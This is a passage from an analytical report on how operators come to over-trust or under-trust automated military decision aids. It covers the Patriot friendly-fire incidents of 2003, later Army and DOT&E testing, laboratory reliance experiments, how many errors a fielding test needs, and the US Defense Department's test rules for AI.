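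The Army Research Laboratory counted engagements instead of flights. American units made 11, and two of them destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 48%. Patriot had labeled ten of the engaged tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were right. It had labeled the other as an anti-radiation missile, but that track was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why Lee and See's idea of specificity matters, since success against ballistic missiles was no reason to trust the label for anti-radiation missiles.

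### Crew trust and the wartime mission

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air-defense branch, asked the laboratory how the incidents had happened. He worried about what he called crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Training did not cover the software's known errors, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews practiced routines instead of judgment, and in Hawley's view they had done what the Army taught them to do. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

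The team's account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction. Nobody had measured the crews' trust before the war or compared their behavior with that of crews trained differently. Hawley was also not a disinterested observer. In 1992 he had drafted a paper on the dangers of automated air defense, and he had tried and failed to persuade Patriot's developers to be cautious with the automatic mode. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American name for the invasion).

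An account of the shootdowns should arguably start with Patriot's mission and treat crew trust as secondary. Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which commanders feared might carry chemical warheads. Otherwise, it could fire only to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if crews couldn't tell a missile from an airplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) also examines the controls and communications around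 the crew. Narrower criteria, a working IFF or a different route might have saved the Tornado regardless of how much the crew trusted their software.

The mission explains only part of what happened. The need for speed justified automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but the crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was an anti-radiation missile and, by the British estimate, had a minute to decide whether to fire. Waiting would have been dangerous if that classification was right, because the missile would have been heading for their own position. But their training had given them little basis for judging how often such classifications were wrong. The mission also influenced how much crews trusted the software, since the Army taught them to rely on it partly because missile defense seemed to require it.

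After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Patriot crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they didn't launch at anything else either. Hawley points out that crews often have too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming. Restrictive rules therefore reduce friendly fire at the risk of letting missiles through.

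The same problems appeared in peacetime tests both before and after the war, so the wartime mission does not fully explain them.

### What two decades of tests had recorded

During a test in 2006 and 2007, the Army officer who represented Patriot's users asked Hawley's team how the Army, which had studied soldiers' performance on Patriot for more than 20 years, had missed the problems the team was now reporting. The team reviewed the available assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s, when the Army started MANPRINT, its human-systems integration program.

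A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Many of the human-performance problems that later appeared in Iraq had also begun to show up in test results, though Hawley doesn't list them test by test. He says reviewers ignored or played down some that were serious enough to hold up the system. Most often they called them isolated training issues that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed.

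Hawley's team thought the problems arose because operators were losing effective control as the software took over more of each engagement, and because supervising that software required more expertise than crews had. The team found that the reports described the problems but discussed neither cause. The reports also never mentioned the Vincennes or other well-known failures in automated systems.

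The assessors' methods made these conditions hard to see. Early assessments checked controls, displays and symbols against a military design standard, and collected experienced users' opinions through questionnaires and interviews. That was reasonable for equipment that people operated by hand, but the assessments stayed much the same after upgrades turned the operators into supervisors. Questionnaires are a poor way to find such problems because operators new to a function often "don't know what they don't know". For example, a crew who have never seen Patriot mislabel a jet can't report how they would respond.

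The Army's division of responsibilities made the problem worse. MANPRINT had separate specialists for equipment design, staffing, training and safety, and nobody had to combine their findings. Over-reliance on automation involves both design and training, so no single specialty fully covered it. Test planners also treated soldiers' performance as secondary by classing it as a "supportability" issue rather than part of system performance.

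Even a clear finding about training did not require anyone to fix the problem. When a test exposes a hardware fault, Army rules require the program manager to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors the repairs. Other commands are responsible for training, and in the 2006–07 test the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to make them produce a plan. It could tell them about the problem, but they didn't have to respond.

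The most serious omission was that testers had evidence about Patriot's accuracy but had not established whether operators improved on it by catching errors. The Army knew that the system sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that crews would compensate, but Hawley found that testers had "never verified" this.

Testing this would have required mixing real threats with friendly aircraft that the software labeled as missiles. Fogarty had proposed a similar test for Aegis exercises, with drones flown like airliners. Testers would have needed to count missed missiles as well as mistaken shots, because a crew that never fired would score perfectly on friendly aircraft.

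The last major test before the war was too small to examine much of this. According to its list of reports, the Pentagon's office of operational testing (DOT&E) completed its report on the new PAC-3 version of Patriot in October 2002, five months before the invasion. DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, published after the war, says that the test showed PAC-3 to be effective against a limited set of threats, but that the test and the war both revealed "significant problems". The Army could test only one battery at a time because it had only one flight mission simulator, which feeds artificial targets into real Patriot equipment. The test was therefore unlikely to expose a failure like the F/A-18 shootdown, where a battalion gave an order without taking account of how its batteries would respond.

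DOT&E called for tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft. It later added, in its report for 2005, that the Army should load the simulators with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The simulators also seem to have lacked a model of IFF. In 2010, DOT&E was still asking the Army to add one, seven years after a silent IFF fault contributed to the Tornado's loss.

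### The remedies and later tests

Hawley's team recommended giving operators more control over engagements and raising their expertise. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, say that people have "positive human control" of a weapon when firing decisions come from conscious problem solving instead of uncritical agreement with the system. This standard is hard to test, because a record of who authorized a launch does not show how they reached the decision. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and training in confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

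The Army made several changes. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes one of them, a control called Weapon Safe. With it on, Patriot can't engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This gave commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003 without the hazard of putting launchers on standby. The Army also tried out a larger command post at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, so that firing decisions would not rest with two people in a van. New software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), addressed many of the technical faults.

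The 2006–07 test was the first major trial of these changes, and Hawley's team evaluated human performance in it. The test unit had completed its scheduled training events but had not met the performance objectives. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

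These results showed that the problem persisted, but they were a poor measure of the remedies because the crews were badly prepared, so a failure could have come from the software, the crew or both. Planners also rewrote test events to match what the crews could do. Hawley uses the GAO's term "hollow test" for an event that meets the requirement to hold a test but reveals little about the system. He reports that his team was under enormous pressure to support the software's release, and that the Army mostly ignored the human-performance problems in its release request.

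DOT&E's finding was consistent with Hawley's. In its report for 2007, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, DOT&E said that PDB-6 had increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Tests of the next version, PDB-6.5, began in late 2008. In its report for 2009, under the same title, DOT&E said that Patriot had again misclassified some targets in the ground tests, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have engaged. After the user test that followed, DOT&E concluded that the system's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training.

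The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, and the Army had trouble testing Patriot against that kind of missile. In a 2008 tracking exercise, an operator had to classify an anti-radiation missile target by hand, and the crew made procedural errors. DOT&E reported that the Army planned to check the corrections in two flight tests, but both targets failed shortly after launch. In 2017, DOT&E was still recommending a flight test against such a target.

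Hawley's team had meanwhile worked with the Air Defense School to build a different kind of course, based on deliberate practice, in which learners work repeatedly on difficult skills. Expert operators taught the demonstration course to soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that participants responded positively, but he gives no figures. Units were later able to obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

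By 2017, Hawley thought the most valuable change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Trainees now faced situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews faced unexpected situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews had learned to recognize particular errors more than to judge when the software was unreliable.

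Hawley had also become less confident that training could solve the problem. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are poor at watching for rare failures and stepping in quickly. He wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He still thought high automation was necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who trusted the system too little.

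Later official tests support his concern about training. In the operational test of PDB-8, which ended in November 2017, Patriot hit all five flight-test targets, but DOT&E found that training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". It said the same had been true in the user tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. It also asked the Army to use test crews with a realistic spread of skill and to launch targets without warning. The Aegis tests of the 1980s had also failed to do this.

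The following year, DOT&E judged PDB-8 to be at least as effective as its predecessor, but reported continuing training shortfalls and new problems in human-systems integration. The test data still supported the decision to field it. Inadequate training isn't the same as over-reliance, and DOT&E's public summaries don't report how often crews caught a wrong label or rejected a correct one. The details of the PDB-8 test are in a classified report.

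There is even less evidence on today's crews. DOT&E reported that the Army postponed its next Patriot user test from June 2021 to March 2022. The Army has since been developing a radar to replace Patriot's, and completed an operational assessment of prototypes in December 2024. According to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, the report on that assessment is classified, and the office planned another classified report after further testing in fiscal year 2026, before the Army issues the radars to Guam.

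## Laboratory trials of aids for telling friend from foe

Patriot's testers knew that the software mislabeled some tracks, but they never established whether crews would catch the mistakes. This is much easier to test in a laboratory, where researchers know what every target is, decide when the aid will be wrong, and can run the same task with and without it. Laboratory trials are less realistic, however, because nothing is at stake and most participants have not been soldiers.

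### A rifle aid that recognizes only friends

Some combat identification aids for ground troops work like the IFF on aircraft, through what Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* calls a "call and response" between two sensors. If the target doesn't answer, the aid reports "unknown". The target could be an enemy, a civilian or, like the Tornado, a friend with broken equipment.

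Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested how 24 university students dealt with that ambiguity in a simulated combat task. Each student worked without the aid and then with it at different levels of reliability. The researchers told half the students how reliable it was and left the rest to judge for themselves.

To measure reliance, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell targets apart from how readily they fire. A soldier who fires at 90% of hostile targets may have sharp eyes or may be firing at nearly everything. The share of friendly targets fired on shows which. If H is the share of hostile targets fired on and F the share of friendly ones, sensitivity is

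d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A soldier who can't tell the two apart has a d′ of zero.

Response bias, written β, is how strong the evidence must be before the soldier fires. At a β of 1, the soldier fires whenever what they see is likelier to come from a hostile target than from a friendly one. At 4 it has to be four times as likely, and at 0.25 they fire even when it is up to four times likelier to come from a friend. The same two shares give its value:

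ln β = [z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2.

The best β depends on the aid's reliability, which here means the share p of "unknown" targets that really are hostile. It also depends on how bad each mistake is:

best β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best β is the odds that an "unknown" target is friendly. The table applies this to a soldier with a d′ of 1.5.

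| Share of "unknown" targets that are hostile | Best β | Hostile targets fired on | Friendly targets fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 67% | 0.5 | 89% | 39% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 95% | 57% |

In the last row, a soldier making ideal use of the aid fires on more than half of the friends whose transponders are silent. That is right only if killing a friend is no worse than letting an enemy go. If a commander considers it four times worse, the best β goes back up to 1 and the soldier fires on 23% of those friends. So nobody can score reliance as good or bad until someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake is, and the engineers who measure the aid's accuracy can't make that judgment.

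Wang and colleagues measured reliance by the change in a student's response bias between the unaided and aided conditions. A student who ignored the aid would show no change, while one who used it well would fire more readily at "unknown" targets as those became more likely to be hostile. Students who knew the aid's reliability came closer to the latter pattern than those who had to estimate it.

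Students who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but there was no significant correlation between believing it was reliable and relying on it. If that holds for soldiers, a crew could remember the correct reliability figure from a briefing and still not act on it. However, with only 24 students, a correlation had to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weaker link.

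Telling people an aid's reliability once, in words, works only if that reliability stays the same, so researchers in the same Canadian program tried showing it on the display. *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a project at Canada's military research agency, summarizes three experiments on reliability and trust (Bryant, 2009). In the third, a graphic that visibly degraded as the aid became less reliable improved people's sensitivity. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when it showed them separately. These results suggest that a test should use the display crews will have in service, because a different layout could change how they rely on the same aid.

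Disclosure does not always work as expected. In a later trial at the agency, participants used software that detected possible targets and had a known bias. Justin Hollands, a co-author of the 2009 experiment, told Motherboard that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This seems to be the wrong response, since someone who knows that an aid raises too many alarms should discount them, unless the bias happens to suit the mix of targets. Hollands also reported that people detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. A test that measured only whether the aid helped would have missed the effect of knowing about the bias.

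The Canadians planned a field evaluation of their model of how soldiers identify targets, and set aside most of the project's last annual budget for it. Bryant looked at a large exercise in Florida in July 2008, but could not have measured the relevant human performance directly there. The forward air controllers, who made many of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part in it. Organizers of other exercises did not want to change their plans, because they had training objectives to meet and an experiment would have altered the pace and activities. The agency dropped the evaluation. An army that wants to test reliance in the field will face the same conflict between training and experiment unless it pays for an exercise designed around the test.

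### The public and West Point cadets

Much larger experiments have used aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

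In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on what the researchers call AI background, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

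The curve is real, but the effect is small. A statistical model that included the type of advice, the difficulty of the round and the participants' characteristics accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who changed their answers. The measure also counts every change, including changes from wrong to right, so it tracks reliance in general, and a high rate isn't necessarily automation bias.

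Relying on advice was also reasonable for many of these people, because they were poor at the task. In practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 right out of five, when guessing would have given them 2.5. But the advice was no better, since it was wrong in half of the advice conditions, whether or not the researchers had described the source as extensively tested. Someone who gave more weight to the "tested" source was relying on a claim that the source's performance did not support.

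In the newest of these experiments, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The reliance figures below cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

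| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all AI-advice trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all AI-advice trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row measures over-reliance, because people can over-rely only when the advice is wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The estimate is based on 20 errors by cadets, and its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%.

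The last row probably overstates under-reliance in both groups. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, there should be about 524 AI-advice trials. The published total is 516, so it appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Since the study defined following advice as switching to match it, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the machine. Either way, the experiment is much better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

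It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but say they can't prove this. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. But none of those factors predicted over-reliance on its own, not even AI background, which training with AI should improve most directly.

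The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibration. In service it often would be, because a system that has passed more tests usually deserves more trust. But in this experiment the description gave the cadets no information about accuracy. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust a system that the Army had tested for two decades.

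All of these people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more careful than real operators. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, lists this step among "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgments and make people think. It cites experiments in which such steps led to more appropriate reliance. Patriot, however, shows its label before the operator has formed a view, so the cadets' 8.3% is a doubtful guide to how often even the same cadets would follow a wrong label at its console.

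### Changing the operator's role while the machine stays the same

Whether advice comes before or after a person's own answer is one of many choices about how to fit a person into a task. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a range of these choices in 2025. In their simulation, an unmanned ground vehicle has to cross a mined road network. A drone scans the road ahead, and either a person or an AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear. One of them then picks the next road. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, because its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain.

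The researchers kept the AI's technical performance constant and changed how it worked with a person. In one arrangement, the person and the AI split the classification by terrain, so that each handled what it did best. In another, the AI classified everything and the person took over cases where its confidence was too low. The person's threshold for stepping in fell with each correct AI decision, to represent growing trust, and rose by 20% after the vehicle hit a mine. A third arrangement let the AI overrule the person when it was at least 10 percentage points more confident. For choosing roads, the person might approve a route, select one from several, veto one or only tell the AI to be more cautious.

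The researchers measured travel time, path length, mines hit and both kinds of classification error. The arrangement, the environment and the combination of the two all made a significant difference. Some arrangements of the human-AI team performed outside the range between a person alone and an AI alone. Enlarging the map, with the same density of mines and the same confidence levels, greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

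Statistical significance is a weak standard for a simulation, since running it more times can make even a tiny difference significant. The simulated person is also a set of rules that the researchers wrote, so the results can't show how much a soldier's trust drops after a mine strike. They do show that testing the aid alone, even perfectly, is not enough to predict the outcome. A program that switches an operator from approving each recommendation to vetoing some of them has changed the system, so earlier results on reliance may no longer apply even if the aid's code is the same.

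### Correcting trust during use

All of these experiments measure reliance at the end. If an aid's reliability changes during a mission, the operator has to adjust while using it, and people tend to adjust late. Marusich and colleagues describe this lag and note that most studies of how trust changes over time used a single system with constant reliability. People's trust becomes more settled as they gain experience with such a system, which is reasonable only while its reliability stays constant. The paper presents no new data, but it cites work in which prompting people who seemed to rely too much or too little on an aid helped reduce the lag.

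*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed that tries to do this automatically. The testbed was a chatbot based on a commercial language model, used for civilian tasks in hiring, finance and law. Fifteen people, some of them experts in the field, took part in sessions that produced 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers or had the chatbot correct them.

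At each step the software estimated the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculated trust mostly from whether the user accepted the answer and partly from the user's ratings. It based trustworthiness on the observer's notes about flaws and corrections. If trust exceeded trustworthiness by more than a set margin, 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the task, the software flagged over-trust and told the user to verify the output. If trust fell short by more than that margin, the software encouraged the user to rely on the system.

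When the software showed only a warning about over-trust, the user's measured trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Trust also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 inserted flaws, for experts and non-experts alike.

Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, which made them look far more successful. But correcting an answer automatically raised the system's trustworthiness score, which narrows the gap even if the user's trust doesn't change. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose too. Nothing suggests that users became better at spotting the next flaw. An armed force could not use this method in combat, because it requires an observer who already knows that the output is wrong.

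The testbed also began every session with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, taken from the language model's result on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. As a result, it classed every participant as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the estimate should start from evidence about the task at hand. Any military version would face the same problem, since it could correct an operator's trust only as well as it could estimate the aid's accuracy in the current conditions. The study was designed to find faults in the testbed, and with 15 participants and no comparison group, it can't establish how such a system would affect operators in general.

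### How many errors a fielding test needs

An official could not use any of these experiments to approve an aid. A test for that purpose would need a standard, for example that operators catch at least 90% of the aid's errors, and enough errors to show with 95% confidence that operators meet it.

If operators caught exactly 90% of errors, the probability of their catching 29 independent errors in a row would be 0.9 to the 29th power, or about 0.047. That is under 5%, so catching all 29 is enough to meet the standard. Catching 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because the probability would be 0.052. One miss raises the number of errors needed to 46, and two misses raise it to 61.

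An aid that is wrong 2% of the time needs about 1,450 recommendations to produce 29 errors on average, and nearly half of tests of that length would produce fewer. Testers would have to plan for nearly 2,000 recommendations to be 95% sure of getting at least 29 errors.

Passing is also hard for good operators. A group that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29, and even one that catches 99% would fail about a quarter of the time. To give a good crew a fair chance of passing, testers have to collect more errors and allow some misses. Cadets in the West Point experiment would not have met the standard, even though they followed only an estimated 8.3% of the wrong advice they faced in roughly 250 trials. The interval reaches 12.1%, so it doesn't rule out a rate above 10%.

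Trials need more errors when those errors are not independent. Ten errors shown to one operator provide less evidence than ten independent ones, because a careless operator will miss several. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per operator and ρ measures how alike one operator's results are. With ten operators, ten errors each and a ρ of 0.2, the 100 errors carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Errors that share a cause, such as the same truck in the same dust cloud, also carry less information. If commanders want the 90% assurance separately for clear air and for dust, they need 29 errors in each.

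The test also has to include enough correct answers to measure under-reliance. If operators catch 90% of the errors of an aid that is 98% accurate, they add 1.8 percentage points to the final score. But if they also reject 5% of its correct answers, they lose 4.9 points and finish at 94.9%, worse than the aid alone. To do better than the aid, they have to reject fewer than about 1.8% of its correct answers. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 165 correct answers, with none rejected.

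Testers can shorten the test by seeding errors, putting 29 among 290 recommendations instead of waiting for 29 to occur in 1,450. But the aid then seems to be wrong 10% of the time, five times its real rate, and some evidence suggests this could make operators more watchful than they would be in the field. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

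Testers can avoid much of this by spreading the errors over more people. If 29 operators each judge 50 recommendations, including one seeded error, the total is again 1,450 judgments, and the error rate matches the aid's real one. Seeding then doesn't reduce the number of judgments, but it guarantees the 29 errors, lets testers choose where each one appears, and makes the results independent as long as the operators don't talk between sessions. The difficulty is finding 29 trained operators, or 29 crews if a crew makes the decision.

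The seeded errors also have to resemble the ones the aid will make. Testers can work these out from the rules of a programmed system, as with a Patriot criterion broad enough to include a descending jet, but they generally can't do this for a learned system. An invented error may be easier to spot than a real one because it looks strange. Replaying mistakes the aid made in developmental testing is safer, although this covers only failures that have already occurred, and a retrained version may make different ones.

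Testers can partly check whether seeding errors has made operators more watchful. They can run some sessions without seeded errors and compare how long operators spend on correct outputs and how many other sources they open. If operators check more carefully in the seeded sessions, the catch rate from those sessions is higher than it would be in service. Testers can also see whether operators catch more errors late in a session than early on. If each operator sees only one error, testers need to vary its position from one operator to the next. An error that follows 49 correct recommendations is the closest to what operators will meet in service.

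## What United States test rules require

A test that measures over-reliance and under-reliance requires trained operators, cases with known answers and time in a crowded schedule. Program managers are more likely to pay for one if a rule requires it. Slides on testing AI from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, distinguish instructions and manuals, which set out what programs must do, from guidebooks, which advise them how to do it.

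The main binding documents are Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI. Both require officials to examine the operator as well as the machine, but neither sets a standard for how well operators must rely on an aid. The manual also does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), including the commercial language models that the Pentagon now wants to adopt within weeks of their release.

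### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator must do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, identify and rank possible targets. A weapon with a built-in decision aid is therefore usually semi-autonomous.

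Designers of both kinds must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Testers can't turn the phrase into a pass mark, though the vagueness may be sensible policy.

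The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that fire with nobody in the loop at that moment. The directive requires human judgment, but a commander can exercise it earlier by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. A Pentagon official described the rule more loosely in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

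The rules on displays are more concrete. The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and it must show the system's status. Both requirements are relevant to earlier accidents, since the Patriot director who called launchers to "ready" in 2003 did not expect the system to fire by itself, and the new watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF was down. Testers can check such requirements directly by asking operators partway through a run what the system will do next and which of its sensors are working.

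The directive also defines failure to include human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". Programs must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a system that never engages anything would not comply. In principle, these provisions cover over-reliance and at least some under-reliance. But although the directive makes an official responsible for setting minimum thresholds for the autonomy's performance, it doesn't assign anyone to set one for the operator's reliance. The military services must certify that operators have been trained, which is easier to document than whether the training worked.

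The most demanding check is a senior review before fielding, in which two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the weapon's interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review and go through ordinary acquisition approval. So do autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. A Patriot battery defending a base against ballistic missiles would seem to qualify for this exemption, even in automatic mode.

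Exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review makes sense if the operator's choice of target is a real check on the software, but nobody had verified this for Patriot. Under the exemption, a weapon's safety can depend on an operator catching its errors, yet the weapon skips the review where senior officials would ask for a demonstration of human judgment.

The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so many decision aids fall outside it. Software on a command-post laptop that finds targets in video may influence a decision to kill as much as software inside a missile launcher does, but whether it counts as part of a weapon system is partly a matter of interpretation. In July 2026, Just Security argued that definitions built around the weapon are a poor fit for uses like those in the war in Iran, where AI was already advising on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon.

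President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026. The rewrite was still pending in late July, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

### What testers must evaluate about the user

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 covers decision aids whether or not they are part of a weapon, provided the department acquires them through its formal system. It took effect in December 2024. Operational test agencies must evaluate, among other things:

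- how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope, and also when it leaves that envelope
- "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", including whether the user can interpret its decisions
- whether the user can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome.

The item on prediction comes closest to calibration in Lee and See's sense. An operator who can predict that the aid will do well in clear air and badly in dust knows when to rely on it. The requirement to test outside the envelope is especially useful for a learned system, because its developers often can't say where its performance will collapse.

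The item on confidence is weaker because it covers only whether confidence exists, and the important question is whether the system's performance justifies it. Patriot crews had plenty of confidence in their system in 2003. A test report that followed the item literally could record high confidence in a poor aid as a good result.

Testing whether operators recognize unexpected behavior partly tests for over-reliance. Testers could insert errors and count how many the operators catch. But a wrong output doesn't always look unexpected. The software's label on the Tornado looked like any other anti-radiation missile label, with no obvious sign of a mistake. A test limited to strange behavior, such as a track that jumps across the screen, would miss plausible errors like this one.

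Nothing on the list explicitly concerns under-reliance. Testers could examine it under a more general item, the effectiveness of "human-machine teaming", or under accuracy, since the manual at one point counts the human as part of the system. The list also includes workload, but the term there refers to how much work the system can handle. Human factors researchers use it for the load on the operator, which pushes a tired crew to accept outputs they doubt.

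The manual sets no pass mark for any of these items. A program must have a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming that includes metrics for the model, "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". The program could also require operators to catch 90% of the aid's errors while rejecting no more than 2% of its correct answers, or it could promise a questionnaire and a few interviews. Either would give testers something to report under each heading.

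A reasonable argument against a universal figure is that the right balance of errors changes with the mission. Overlooking an aid's mistake matters more when the aid directs missiles at a false target than when it missorts a maintenance request. But a rule could still require every program to set its own limits and justify them before the test. Otherwise, officials can decide after seeing the results that whatever the operators did was good enough.

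### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual's procedures focus on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known right answers. The Department of Defense states that the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature, but gives no date.

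The exclusion has a technical basis. With a supervised image classifier, testers know whether each picture shows a missile launcher, so they can score both the aid and the operator. They often can't score a learned policy's individual choices this way. Generative AI raises a different problem, because a language model asked for a plan can give several acceptable answers, change them when asked again, or include one false statement in an otherwise sound page. An operator may keep nine sentences and rewrite the tenth, and a count of accepted and rejected outputs can't record that partial acceptance.

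These difficulties explain why the department left the two types out, but they are also reasons to worry more about operators relying on those types. An operator can check a picture of a truck by looking at the truck, but may need hours to verify a plan for moving a brigade, and may have asked for the plan because time was short.

Systems of these types can still go through operational testing under the department's general test policy, and a learned policy that controls a weapon must meet Directive 3000.09 however the software learned. However, testers aren't required to evaluate the three items about the user. They may still do so, but a program manager short of money can point out that the manual doesn't apply.

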